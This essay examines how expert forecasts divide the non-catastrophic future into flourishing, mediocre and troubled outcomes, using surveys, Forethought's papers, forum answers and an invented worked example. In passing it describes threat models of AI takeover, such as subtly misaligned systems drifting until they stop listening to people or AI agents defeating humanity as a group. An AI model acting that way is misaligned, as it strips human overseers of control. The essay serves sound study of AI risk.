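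The panel did give probabilities for how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They used a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for the lower levels. But the scale measures only the size of the impact, so a technology could reach level 10 by making everyone's life wonderful or by ending human life.

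### What worries researchers besides extinction

Researchers also worry about many outcomes that would belong in the remainder. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%)
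- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

Grace and colleagues admit that a scenario might cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The answers therefore can't be converted into probabilities for troubled outcomes.

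A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats didn't feature prominently in the replies. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in its own survey. The two results are compatible, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about something less terrible that seems almost certain.

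Researchers closer to frontier AI development also raised concerns about who will hold power. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees' most frequent concerns were concentration of power and AI-assisted progress speeding up out of public view, both of which could happen without anyone dying or any AI system disobeying.

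*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does give probabilities, from 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds of questions. Assuming business as usual, they gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With practical countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

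If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They surely aren't independent, because several could come from the same AI systems or the same failures of government, so the combined chance could be much lower. "Catastrophic" here also means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By Carlsmith's comparison, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so an event could count as catastrophic without having lasting effects on the world.

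### How far to trust the quarter

The finding that "extremely good" makes up a quarter of the remainder depends on how respondents understood the labels. AI Impacts gave examples for the two extremes but none for the three answers between them. Its example for "extremely good", "rapid growth in human flourishing", would be much better than today but could still fall far short of what was possible, so it isn't the same as a flourishing outcome. "More or less neutral" describes the impact of HLMI, not the quality of the future, so a wonderful world that would have been just as wonderful without HLMI would count as neutral.

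The label for the worst outcomes has similar problems. AI Impacts says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that it's unclear exactly which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers are often more worried about those than about extinction.

Even with more detailed labels, people would disagree about which futures deserve them. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said AI will leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. A researcher who expects the welfare to be lavish might call this future extremely good, while someone who values earning a living might call it bad. Teslo also reports a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, which found that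 they don't regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable.

"In the long run" doesn't specify a date either, so two respondents could put the same history at opposite ends of the scale, as they might with the thousand-year dictatorship that gives way to an excellent civilisation.

Few respondents had thought hard about these questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the survey took about 15 minutes. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion, one critic doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. Another participant replied that AI Impacts wanted the views of people who publish in machine learning and had never presented them as specialists in risk.

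Hasty answers alone could produce the quarter. Someone with no opinion might give each of the five options 20%. Removing "extremely bad" leaves 80%, and "extremely good" is a quarter of that. The real respondents weren't all doing this, since they gave far less than 20% to "extremely bad" and mostly thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones. But the middle outcomes may have received some of their probability because they made up three of the five options. Changing the number of options would test this. AI Impacts tried several wordings of its extinction question, but gave everyone the same five options in this one.

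Other parts of the survey show how much wording can matter. Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, but they didn't give machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take such results as signs that their respondents aren't accurate forecasters.

Selection bias is probably a smaller problem than the 15% response rate suggests. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, which counts against some critics' suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes,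 good or bad. A fuller sample might therefore put slightly more probability on middling outcomes, though only about one in ten of the people invited were women. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. A likely reason for the gap is that people chose to attend because of the subject, though the audience also answered more than two years after the researchers and chose from ranges instead of typing a number.

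Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects to the middle answers. He thinks respondents are wise to be very uncertain, but that it makes little sense to expect a middling or neutral result from machines that outperform humans at everything. A respondent who was merely unsure whether the future would be wonderful or terrible should have put the probability on those extremes rather than on a so-so outcome.

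The objection is strong against "more or less neutral". If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they will probably change work, war and government, and it would take a remarkable coincidence for the gains and losses to cancel out. A probability of 21% seems high for such a coincidence, though it is possible, since people still argue about whether agriculture made the first farmers better off.

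Removing the neutral answer and dividing its 21 points among the other four in proportion to their size raises "extremely good" from a quarter of the remainder to a third (23 divided by 70). "On balance good" and "on balance bad" still make up the other two thirds, and neither requires gains and losses to cancel out. HLMI could end most diseases and also entrench a few governments for centuries, and a respondent could reasonably call that good or bad on balance.

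## Deciding how much probability lies between utopia and catastrophe

Mowshowitz objected only to neutral outcomes. Some people go further and assign hardly any probability to outcomes between utopia and catastrophe, even those that are good or bad on balance. This all-or-nothing view is the main reason somebody might read a 10% chance of doom as a 90% chance of something close to utopia. If the view is wrong, mediocre and troubled outcomes could make up most of that 90%.

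*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects the view that the future will almost certainly be either near-utopia or catastrophe. It graphs that view as a curve showing how likely the future is to achieve each share of the value it could have had, from 0% to 100%. The curve has a sharp peak at each end and almost nothing between them. The essay traces the view to a simplified story common on LessWrong, in which either somebody solves alignment before building an incredibly powerful AI, which leads to near-utopia, or nobody does and everyone dies.

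### The argument for a thin middle

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence ends scarcity and ignorance. It cures diseases, makes most goods almost free and answers factual questions that people now fight over.
2. Whoever controls it therefore gets nearly everything they want.
3. If it is aligned, it also helps them find and correct their moral mistakes, so that they come to want what is actually good.
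4. If it isn't aligned, it takes control and humans lose everything.
5. No halfway state lasts.

The argument needs the third premise to get from a rich world to a flourishing one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it, and compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. A mind without that handicap might settle questions that people have failed to answer for millennia. It could also end moral disputes that stem from disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligence could tell them who is right.

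In a comment on the LessWrong post *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, someone who works on alignment argues that these questions can wait. The commenter expects that if basically well-intentioned people control the first such system, something like Ord's "long reflection" will follow, in which a secure humanity takes time to work out what to aim for.

The fifth premise rests on an argument about spare capacity. A civilisation that can't quite cope will decline until it collapses, while one with a little spare capacity can use it to improve. It would be a coincidence for a civilisation to have exactly enough capacity to survive and never enough to improve. Over millions of years, even a mediocre world should therefore end up at one extreme or the other.

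| Premise | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends scarcity and ignorance | AI stays superhuman in some fields and poor in others, or people mostly want things that wealth can't multiply, such as status |
| Its controllers get nearly everything they want | Several groups control such systems, want incompatible things and spend their resources threatening one another |
| An aligned system corrects its controllers' moral mistakes | The controllers never ask, or they ignore the answer |
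| A misaligned system leaves humans with nothing | Its aims are only slightly off, or it finds trading with people cheaper than fighting them |
| No halfway state lasts | Technology lets a government or a set of institutions stay in place for ever |

Someone who finds each premise likely may still put substantial probability on outcomes between utopia and catastrophe. Suppose they assume that no catastrophe happens and give each of the first three premises an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The argument therefore supports a flourishing future in only about half of the cases without a catastrophe, though such a future could also come about in other ways.

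### Reasons to expect a wide middle

Soares's prediction of a nearly certain utopia depended on an unusually demanding definition of alignment. A system aligned in the ordinary sense would do what its developers or users intend, which may have little to do with what is good for everyone else. The owners of an AI company could get everything they want while most people live on whatever allowance the owners choose to pay.

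People tend to run out of selfish uses for money before they run out of good causes, so someone with a million times more money than they can enjoy might give most of it away. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this idea with what billionaires do now. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Billionaires can still find things to buy, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who are vastly richer. But it doesn't suggest that people become mostly generous as they get richer, and some people might never run out of selfish wants, such as collecting galaxies.

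Concentrated power makes good outcomes less likely, even when the ruler is chosen at random. Suppose one person in a hundred has good values. A random ruler has a 1% chance of having them, and if power were split equally, people with good values would hold 1% of it. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) explained that an equal split is still better, because people with good values can bargain and so may achieve a lot with a little power. If, for illustration, 1% of the power is enough to secure 30% of the attainable value, an equal split gives a future worth 30%. Giving all the power to a random person gives a 1% chance of nearly everything and a 99% chance of very little, which averages about 1%. The commenter added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

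Partial alignment would also make outcomes between utopia and catastrophe more likely. Training might produce AI systems whose aims are close to the intended ones but don't quite match, and these systems might run the world in ways that people find strange or disappointing without wanting to kill anyone. According to the essay against the two-peaked picture, people will also probably find trading with AI systems much easier than many suppose, which would leave humans with something even if alignment fails.

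The same essay predicts a gradual and uneven transition. AI systems might become superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else, and weaker systems would change the world before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI's early success in mathematics fits this prediction so far. A gradual transition gives institutions time to adapt, but they might adapt badly. Governments could respond late to each wave of unemployment or cyberattacks without ever losing control altogether.

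People could also end up in a world that few of them would have chosen. If AI systems do everything better, people may lose much of what makes them useful to one another, such as teaching, mastering a trade or helping a friend with something the friend can't do alone. This could happen through a long series of convenient choices, without a takeover or a tyrant. Optimists reply that people are good at inventing difficult games and finding them meaningful, and that chess has survived computers that beat everyone. This reply is stronger on achievement than on being needed, because a game doesn't give its players anyone who depends on them.

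### What low doom estimates rest on

In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (April 2023), Greg Colbourn asked people with low estimates of doom from artificial general intelligence (AGI) which scenarios they expected instead. He wanted those who put doom at 1% to 10% to say what happens in the other 90% to 99%. The answers on the Effective Altruism Forum contained many reasons to expect survival but few descriptions of anything like utopia.

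In one of the most detailed answers, Matthew Barnett gave a single-digit percentage chance that AI systems suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone, though he gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from any cause. In the future he found most likely, AI improves without sudden jumps, governments regulate it before it becomes dangerous, and most systems are only slightly misaligned. Competition then pushes people to hand over nearly every job to AI, including management. Wages fall to near zero, and a large welfare state supports people who own no capital. Inequality is very high, but the vast majority of people are materially better off than was normal in 2023. In the last step, the world "continues to evolve with AIs in control."

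Colbourn replied that subtle misalignment could still erase nearly all the value of such a future. He later found that Barnett had told almost the same story a month earlier as his "modal tale of AI doom". In that version, the AI systems' values drift after humans retire, until the systems stop listening to people and humanity loses its power or dies out. The same chain of events therefore leads to both Barnett's most likely future and his typical doom. Barnett put the doom version below 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the drift and ask how to prevent it.

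In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also says he expects alignment to be fairly easy, because evaluating an action is usually easier than coming up with it. People should therefore be able to spot and correct bad behaviour during training in a system slightly smarter than they are, then use that system to help align the next one. If this works, a hostile takeover becomes much less likely, but we still wouldn't know what people will ask their obedient systems to do.

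David Johnston answered with a product of three probabilities:

- People invest at least a common-sense amount in keeping AI controllable (99%).
- No sudden change makes that investment inadequate (65%).
- Human politics, with AI's help, also produces an acceptable outcome (70%).

Together these give 45%. The exit calculation used for Carlsmith's premises assigns 19% of the probability (0.99 × 0.65 × 0.30) to futures where people keep AI under control but politics fails. An estimate of AI takeover would leave all 19 points in the remainder, though some of these futures might be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. Johnston warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously, and he left some extra probability for worlds where control is harder but people invest more in it.

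Other answers were bleaker or vaguer. One participant expected AI agents that behave more like corporations than like people and could defeat humanity as a competing group, though not individually. Most people would survive, at least at first, but they would permanently lose the chance to steer civilisation. Another suggested that humans might be more useful to AI alive than dead, and noted that this covers everything from constant torture to successful alignment. A third put the chance of doom below 10% but couldn't describe the other outcomes.

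Some participants argued that doom is unlikely because it requires several uncertain claims to be true at once. That is a fair reason for a low estimate, but it also applies to near-utopia, so it shifts probability towards outcomes between the two.

### How a good world could fall far short

Suppose things go better than Barnett expects. People stay in charge, and a hundred billion happy people live in peace, rich and free, in the common-sense utopia that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagined. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even this world would probably miss most of the value humanity could have achieved.

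One argument starts with history. Since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. These practices came from people's beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is under way today, though they differ on which one. Animal advocates point to factory farms, opponents of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, socialists to extreme inequality, and many religious people to the spread of unbelief. If even one of these views is right, a great many people are living through a moral disaster they don't recognise.

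More wealth wouldn't necessarily fix such mistakes, and new technology would make others possible. People might own digital minds as property, which could be wrong even if the minds enjoy their work. They might instead give them the vote and soon be outnumbered, which could be just as disastrous if human values matter in a special way. Or they might fill the galaxy with beings in permanent bliss who have no knowledge or friendships. That would be close to ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. Many of these choices have no option that is safe on most reasonable moral views.

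The other argument is mathematical. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. The factors might be how well people treat digital minds, how many people there are, how diverse their lives are, and so on. In an invented example with five factors at 0.7 each, every factor looks respectable, but the product is poor:

value = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

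If the five factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.87 for their product to reach 0.5, the threshold for a mostly-great future. One low factor can also keep the product well below that threshold. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.1, their average is 0.82 but their product is 0.1.

Forethought's own version draws each of the five factors at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. About one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48, which Forethought treats as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. A future counts as mostly great if it is worth at least half of that, or 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures are.

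These results depend on multiplying, which the arithmetic itself doesn't justify. Moorhouse and MacAskill support it with an analogy to a person who has everything except good mental health. Severe depression can spoil the enjoyment of money, friends and work, so that person's wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to what it would be without the depression. Some flaws in a civilisation may work the same way, but others may only subtract value. For example, if people ban one valuable kind of experience, the rest of their lives may be no worse. The value falls less if more of the flaws subtract instead of multiplying.

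*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* criticises the model for leaving out futures worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Responding to a similar point in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely. Including them would reclassify some mediocre futures as troubled, or as catastrophes if the harm were permanent.

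### Which theories make the target narrow

How many futures count as mostly-great also depends on what makes a future valuable. Forethought calls a theory of value "fussy" if it implies that few futures come close to the best, and "easygoing" if it implies that many do.

| Theory of value | What a mostly-great future requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to the resources people use well | Using most of about 20 billion galaxies for almost exactly the right thing | fussy |
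| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Practically the same, because humanity's contribution is too small for the ceiling to matter | fussy |
| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, and good and bad count separately | Almost no bad things anywhere | fussy |
| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, and bad things first cancel against good ones | A modest civilisation with more good than bad | easygoing |

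The theory that counts good and bad separately is fussy because a small amount of bad can greatly lower the total, however large the civilisation. Suppose a utopia around one star gets half the maximum score for good. If good and bad are symmetrical, misery around one star gets half the maximum score for bad. A civilisation that has filled 10 billion trillion stars with happiness but also contains one star's worth of misery then scores nearly 1 for good and minus 0.5 for bad, which totals less than 0.5.

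Many people will feel that something has gone wrong here. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary on another forum where Moorhouse posts as finm, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they think it is mistaken. A reader who trusts the intuition should value common-sense utopia at more than 0.1, though not necessarily at more than 0.5.

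Moorhouse points out that the joy, freedom and discovery in a low-scoring world would still be real. Many of the worlds that rank between utopia and catastrophe on a fussy theory may therefore be ones that almost anyone alive now would be delighted to live in.

### Whether people would aim for the best

People can still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal make an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. *Convergence and Compromise*, also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether people in the future would try to reach a mostly-great future and succeed.

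People might all converge on the right aims. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it. But most people with power would have to both hold the right moral view and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely even under fairly good conditions.

People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. That agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions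 are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Past moral progress is only modest evidence of more to come. Much of it happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do. Digital minds might not do it either, if their designers make them unable to complain.

If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't want to follow them. If there are none, there is no obvious reason people who start with different moral views would end up with exactly the same one. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best.

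*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful about reflection. It expects people's views to converge a lot on questions such as whether enslaving people is wrong, and less on matters of taste, such as ice cream. If that is right, reflection could rule out many troubled futures. It would do less to turn a mediocre future into a mostly-great one on a fussy theory, because people would also need to agree on much finer details.

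MacAskill and Moorhouse have more hope for trade. A multimillionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them without owning much of the world's wealth, because other people care about them less. Similarly, most people might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible in all the other galaxies. Both groups could get nearly everything they want. Superintelligence could help by finding such deals and making unbreakable contracts.

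Trade has its own difficulties:

- Two groups that both want as many resources as possible have little to offer each other. If each has its own very specific best use for a galaxy, a compromise may be worth little more to either than half the galaxies.
- Somebody who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people carry out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good.
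- If only a few people hold power, the right values may not be represented among them at all.
- A majority could ban the very things that a minority values most.

If people can prevent such threats, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on every theory it considers except those where value grows in proportion to resources. The critique of the series questions whether the right conditions are likely, since trade matters only if a minority with significant power holds the correct moral view. The essay's argument does require both conditions, but that minority could be as small as about one in a million, weighted by power.

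In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it might be. He raised that estimate to nearly 10% after first encountering the essay's arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. He notes in the essay's summary that the estimate excludes the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

The 5–10% is an average value, not the probability of a mostly-great future, but it limits that probability. If no future is worth less than 0 and a fraction *p* of futures are worth more than 0.5, the average must be at least 0.5 × *p*. The chance of a mostly-great future is therefore at most 20% if the average is 0.1, and at most 10% if it is 0.05. On MacAskill's estimate, if humanity survives, in his sense, there is at least an 80% chance that the future won't be mostly-great.

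### Objections that would shrink the middle

The factors might not be independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well may also get the other questions right. Moorhouse points out that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving the average of any single factor.

Suppose, for example, that each of the five factors has an even chance of being 1 or 0.4, so each still averages 0.7. If they are independent, the future's value averages 0.17, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is only 1 in 32, because all five factors have to be 1. If they always move together, half of all futures are worth 1 and the other half about 0.01. The average rises to about 0.51, and the curve has two peaks, as in the all-or-nothing view. But the peak near 0 consists of worlds where all five factors are low, instead of worlds that AI destroyed.

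Some correlation is likely, because the same leaders and AI advisers might handle all these questions. In the forum discussion of the summary, Carl Shulman suggested that better reasoning, improved bargaining and greater wealth could systematically make a civilisation more likely to get things right. But there is little historical evidence for a very strong correlation. Many of the societies that abolished slavery and gave women the vote went on to build factory farms, which killed over 70 billion land animals in 2025.

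Another objection is that the easygoing theory might be correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill dislike how it treats futures in which good and bad almost balance. A million galaxies of misery, offset by just enough happiness elsewhere, would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly-great. A commenter proposed a version that avoids this problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that grows more and more slowly as population rises. MacAskill agreed that it does, and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the basic idea. But he thought this version had other problems, including that it would probably make near-term extinction look good, because very bad futures could outweigh very good ones.

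The fussy theories have strange consequences too. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A theory with that implication isn't obviously more believable than one that gives implausible results when good and bad nearly cancel. Strange consequences alone don't rule out the easygoing theory, and anyone who gives it substantial probability should expect flourishing to be easier than *No Easy Eutopia* suggests.

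Superintelligent advice might also close the gap. It would probably correct many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, which would be a great improvement. But people might not accept moral advice they dislike. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. Someone choosing a partner's birthday present might suspect that endless ethical reflection would tell them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. An adviser might also fail to explain its reasons in a reasonable time, as a modern person would fail to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

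The advice might not be good either. In the thread with Moorhouse, one participant argued that AI could turn out unusually bad at philosophy, because training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. Such systems might even slow progress by making weak ideas persuasive. Another replied that philosophy, unlike science, needs no experiments, and that AI systems had been pretty good at it so far.

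### What should move a reader either way

Readers first need to decide how good an outcome must be to rank above the middle. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a prediction-market question, counts an outcome as okay if it reaches at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. In *Manifold If okay AGI, why*, a commenter asked why 20% should be okay but 0.00002% shouldn't, given how much even a tiny share of the universe could hold. The example with five factors at 0.7 falls just short of 20% but would easily pass a 10% threshold. A reader with an easygoing theory or a low threshold should expect to put less probability in the middle, even if they agree with everyone else about what will happen.

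The probability of intermediate outcomes also depends on how fast AI progresses. If one system pulls far ahead within weeks, institutions have no time to adapt, and the outcome depends almost entirely on that system's aims and on who controls it. The all-or-nothing view is most plausible in this case. If many systems improve over years, compromise, partial failures and slow decline are more likely. Evidence that training tends to produce slightly misaligned systems rather than hostile ones should also raise the probability of intermediate outcomes, mostly by lowering that of catastrophe.

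The weakest premise of the all-or-nothing view is that aligned AI will correct its controllers' moral mistakes, and people can already start to test it by watching what leaders do when an AI adviser shows them that they are wrong about something that benefits them. If leaders regularly change course, a low probability of outcomes between utopia and catastrophe becomes more believable, but if they switch to an adviser that agrees with them, that probability should rise. Until there is better evidence, leaders seem more likely to switch advisers, because people who gained power and knowledge have often kept practices that suited them.

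The prediction-market question includes a warning that people tend to give a category more probability when it is split into many parts. Lists of possible futures usually include many mediocre or troubled ones but only one utopia. Readers who have just gone through a dozen of these middle outcomes should check whether they would have given the middle as much probability before seeing the list.

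## A worked split of one estimate, and how far to trust it

Dana is an invented forecaster, and all her numbers are made up to illustrate the method. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She defines catastrophe as human extinction from any cause, or an AI takeover, by 2100. She assumes that companies and governments keep putting about as much effort into safety as they do now.

To divide the other 90%, Dana asks how each world reached 2100. She asks her questions in a fixed order, so that every world ends up on exactly one route:

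1. Did anyone build transformative AI, meaning systems that change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did? She gives 15% to worlds where nobody did.
2. If somebody did, did AI systems cause serious failures that people then contained? These worlds get 25%. They resemble the branch of Carlsmith's model where trillion-dollar failures stop short of permanent disempowerment.
3. If the systems were safe, who held the power they brought? Dana gives 35% to worlds where many people shared it and 15% to worlds where a few people kept it.

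She then divides each route into three kinds of world. In troubled worlds, serious harm is still going on in 2100. Flourishing worlds are on course to achieve more than half the attainable value, and mediocre worlds less than half. She splits undecided worlds between flourishing and mediocre according to their odds of becoming each.

| Route (invented numbers) | Probability | Flourishing / mediocre / troubled, within the route | Flourishing | Mediocre | Troubled |
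|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 15% | 5 / 65 / 30 | 0.75% | 9.75% | 4.5% |
| Safe AI, power widely shared | 35% | 40 / 50 / 10 | 14% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Safe AI, power held by a few | 15% | 15 / 40 / 45 | 2.25% | 6% | 6.75% |
| Serious failures, contained | 25% | 10 / 50 / 40 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Total | 90% | | 19.5% | 45.75% | 24.75% |

Each figure in the last three columns is the route's probability multiplied by a share. Safe, shared AI has a 35% probability and leads to flourishing 40% of the time, so it contributes 14 percentage points to the probability of flourishing.

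Dana has a reason for each split. Without transformative AI, she expects today's problems to continue and doubts that civilisation will get near its potential. If a few people control safe AI, she worries about repression. After serious failures, she thinks some worlds would recover fully, but others would live with lasting damage or give up most of AI's benefits out of fear. She is most hopeful about safe, shared AI, but thinks people could still easily settle for much less than they could have had.

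### The judgement that matters most

Suppose Dana's colleague accepts every number except the split for safe, shared AI. He thinks a peaceful, rich and free world would already achieve most of what matters, so he changes 40/50/10 to 80/15/5. Flourishing rises from 19.5% to 33.5%, mediocre falls to 33.5% and troubled falls to 23%. Another colleague thinks nearly all the attainable value lies in using distant galaxies well, so she chooses 5/85/10, which lowers flourishing to about 7%.

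All three agree about the probability of catastrophe, and they could agree about every event up to 2100. They disagree mostly about what makes a future good. That disagreement matters more than a large change in the headline estimate would. If Dana doubled the probability of catastrophe to 20% and shrank every route in proportion, the probability of flourishing would fall only from 19.5% to about 17%.

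Safe, shared AI has this much influence partly because it is the largest route. Raising its flourishing share by 40 percentage points adds 14 points to the total. The same rise would add 10 points for contained failures and 6 for either of the smaller routes, and would be harder to justify in those cases.

The troubled total depends more on how widely power is shared and on recovery from failures. If Dana moves 10 percentage points from shared power to power held by a few, troubled outcomes rise from 24.75% to 28.25%, while flourishing drops by 2.5 points.

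### Checking the split

The shares within each route add to 100%, and the four routes and the catastrophe together also add to 100%.

Because of Dana's fixed order, a world where people contain a serious failure and a dictator then takes over counts only as a contained failure. Her 15% for safe AI with power held by a few is therefore lower than her total probability of concentrated power.

She can also answer narrower questions on another day, without looking at the table. If AI systems fail seriously, how likely are people to contain the damage? Her table implies 25 out of 35, or 71%, if every catastrophe begins with such a failure. If she answers 50%, at least one of her numbers needs to change. If the world ends up flourishing, how likely is it that it had safe, shared AI? The table implies 14 out of 19.5, or 72%. If her answers match the table, her beliefs are consistent, though they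 could still all be wrong.

Her choice of categories may also have influenced her, just as the five survey options may have influenced the AI researchers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever categories they are given. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication of related experiments, in which 603 Americans took part. The replication found the effect in most scenarios, though the effect was usually weaker than in the original work.

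Equal shares of the 90% would give 30% to each outcome. If the list had two kinds of mediocre world, equal shares would give 22.5% to flourishing, 45% to the two mediocre kinds together and 22.5% to troubled. This second split is uncomfortably close to Dana's. To check whether the categories influenced her, she could merge mediocre and troubled into "not flourishing" and answer again from scratch. If her estimate for flourishing rises well above 20%, her first answer depended partly on how the outcomes were divided.

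Finally, Dana restates the split as ranges. She gives them as shares of the worlds without catastrophe, so that they remain usable if she changes her headline estimate:

- **Flourishing: 5–40%.** Her colleagues' numbers for safe, shared AI give 8% and 37%.
- **Mediocre: 35–65%.** The same two changes give 37% and 64%.
- **Troubled: 15–40%.** Halving the troubled share in every route gives 14%, and raising each share by half gives 41%.

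The three can't all be at the top of their ranges at once, because they have to add to 100%.

Ranges don't remove the influence of the categories. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also shift with the number of categories. Dana's ranges are also probably too narrow. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed over 60,000 judgements by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so Dana might benefit from practice on questions with known answers.

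### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to Dana's starting figure of 10%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that nobody can justify such a number well enough to base policy on it. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to estimate from, as insurers do with car accidents. Nobody has a model of how societies will handle AI that is comparable to how astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids, by combining physics with records of small impacts.

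That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

We can't use a good track record to decide whom to trust on rare events either. Suppose two forecasters give the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the other to be better would take around a hundred million forecasts, even with a scoring rule that is relatively good at detecting the difference.

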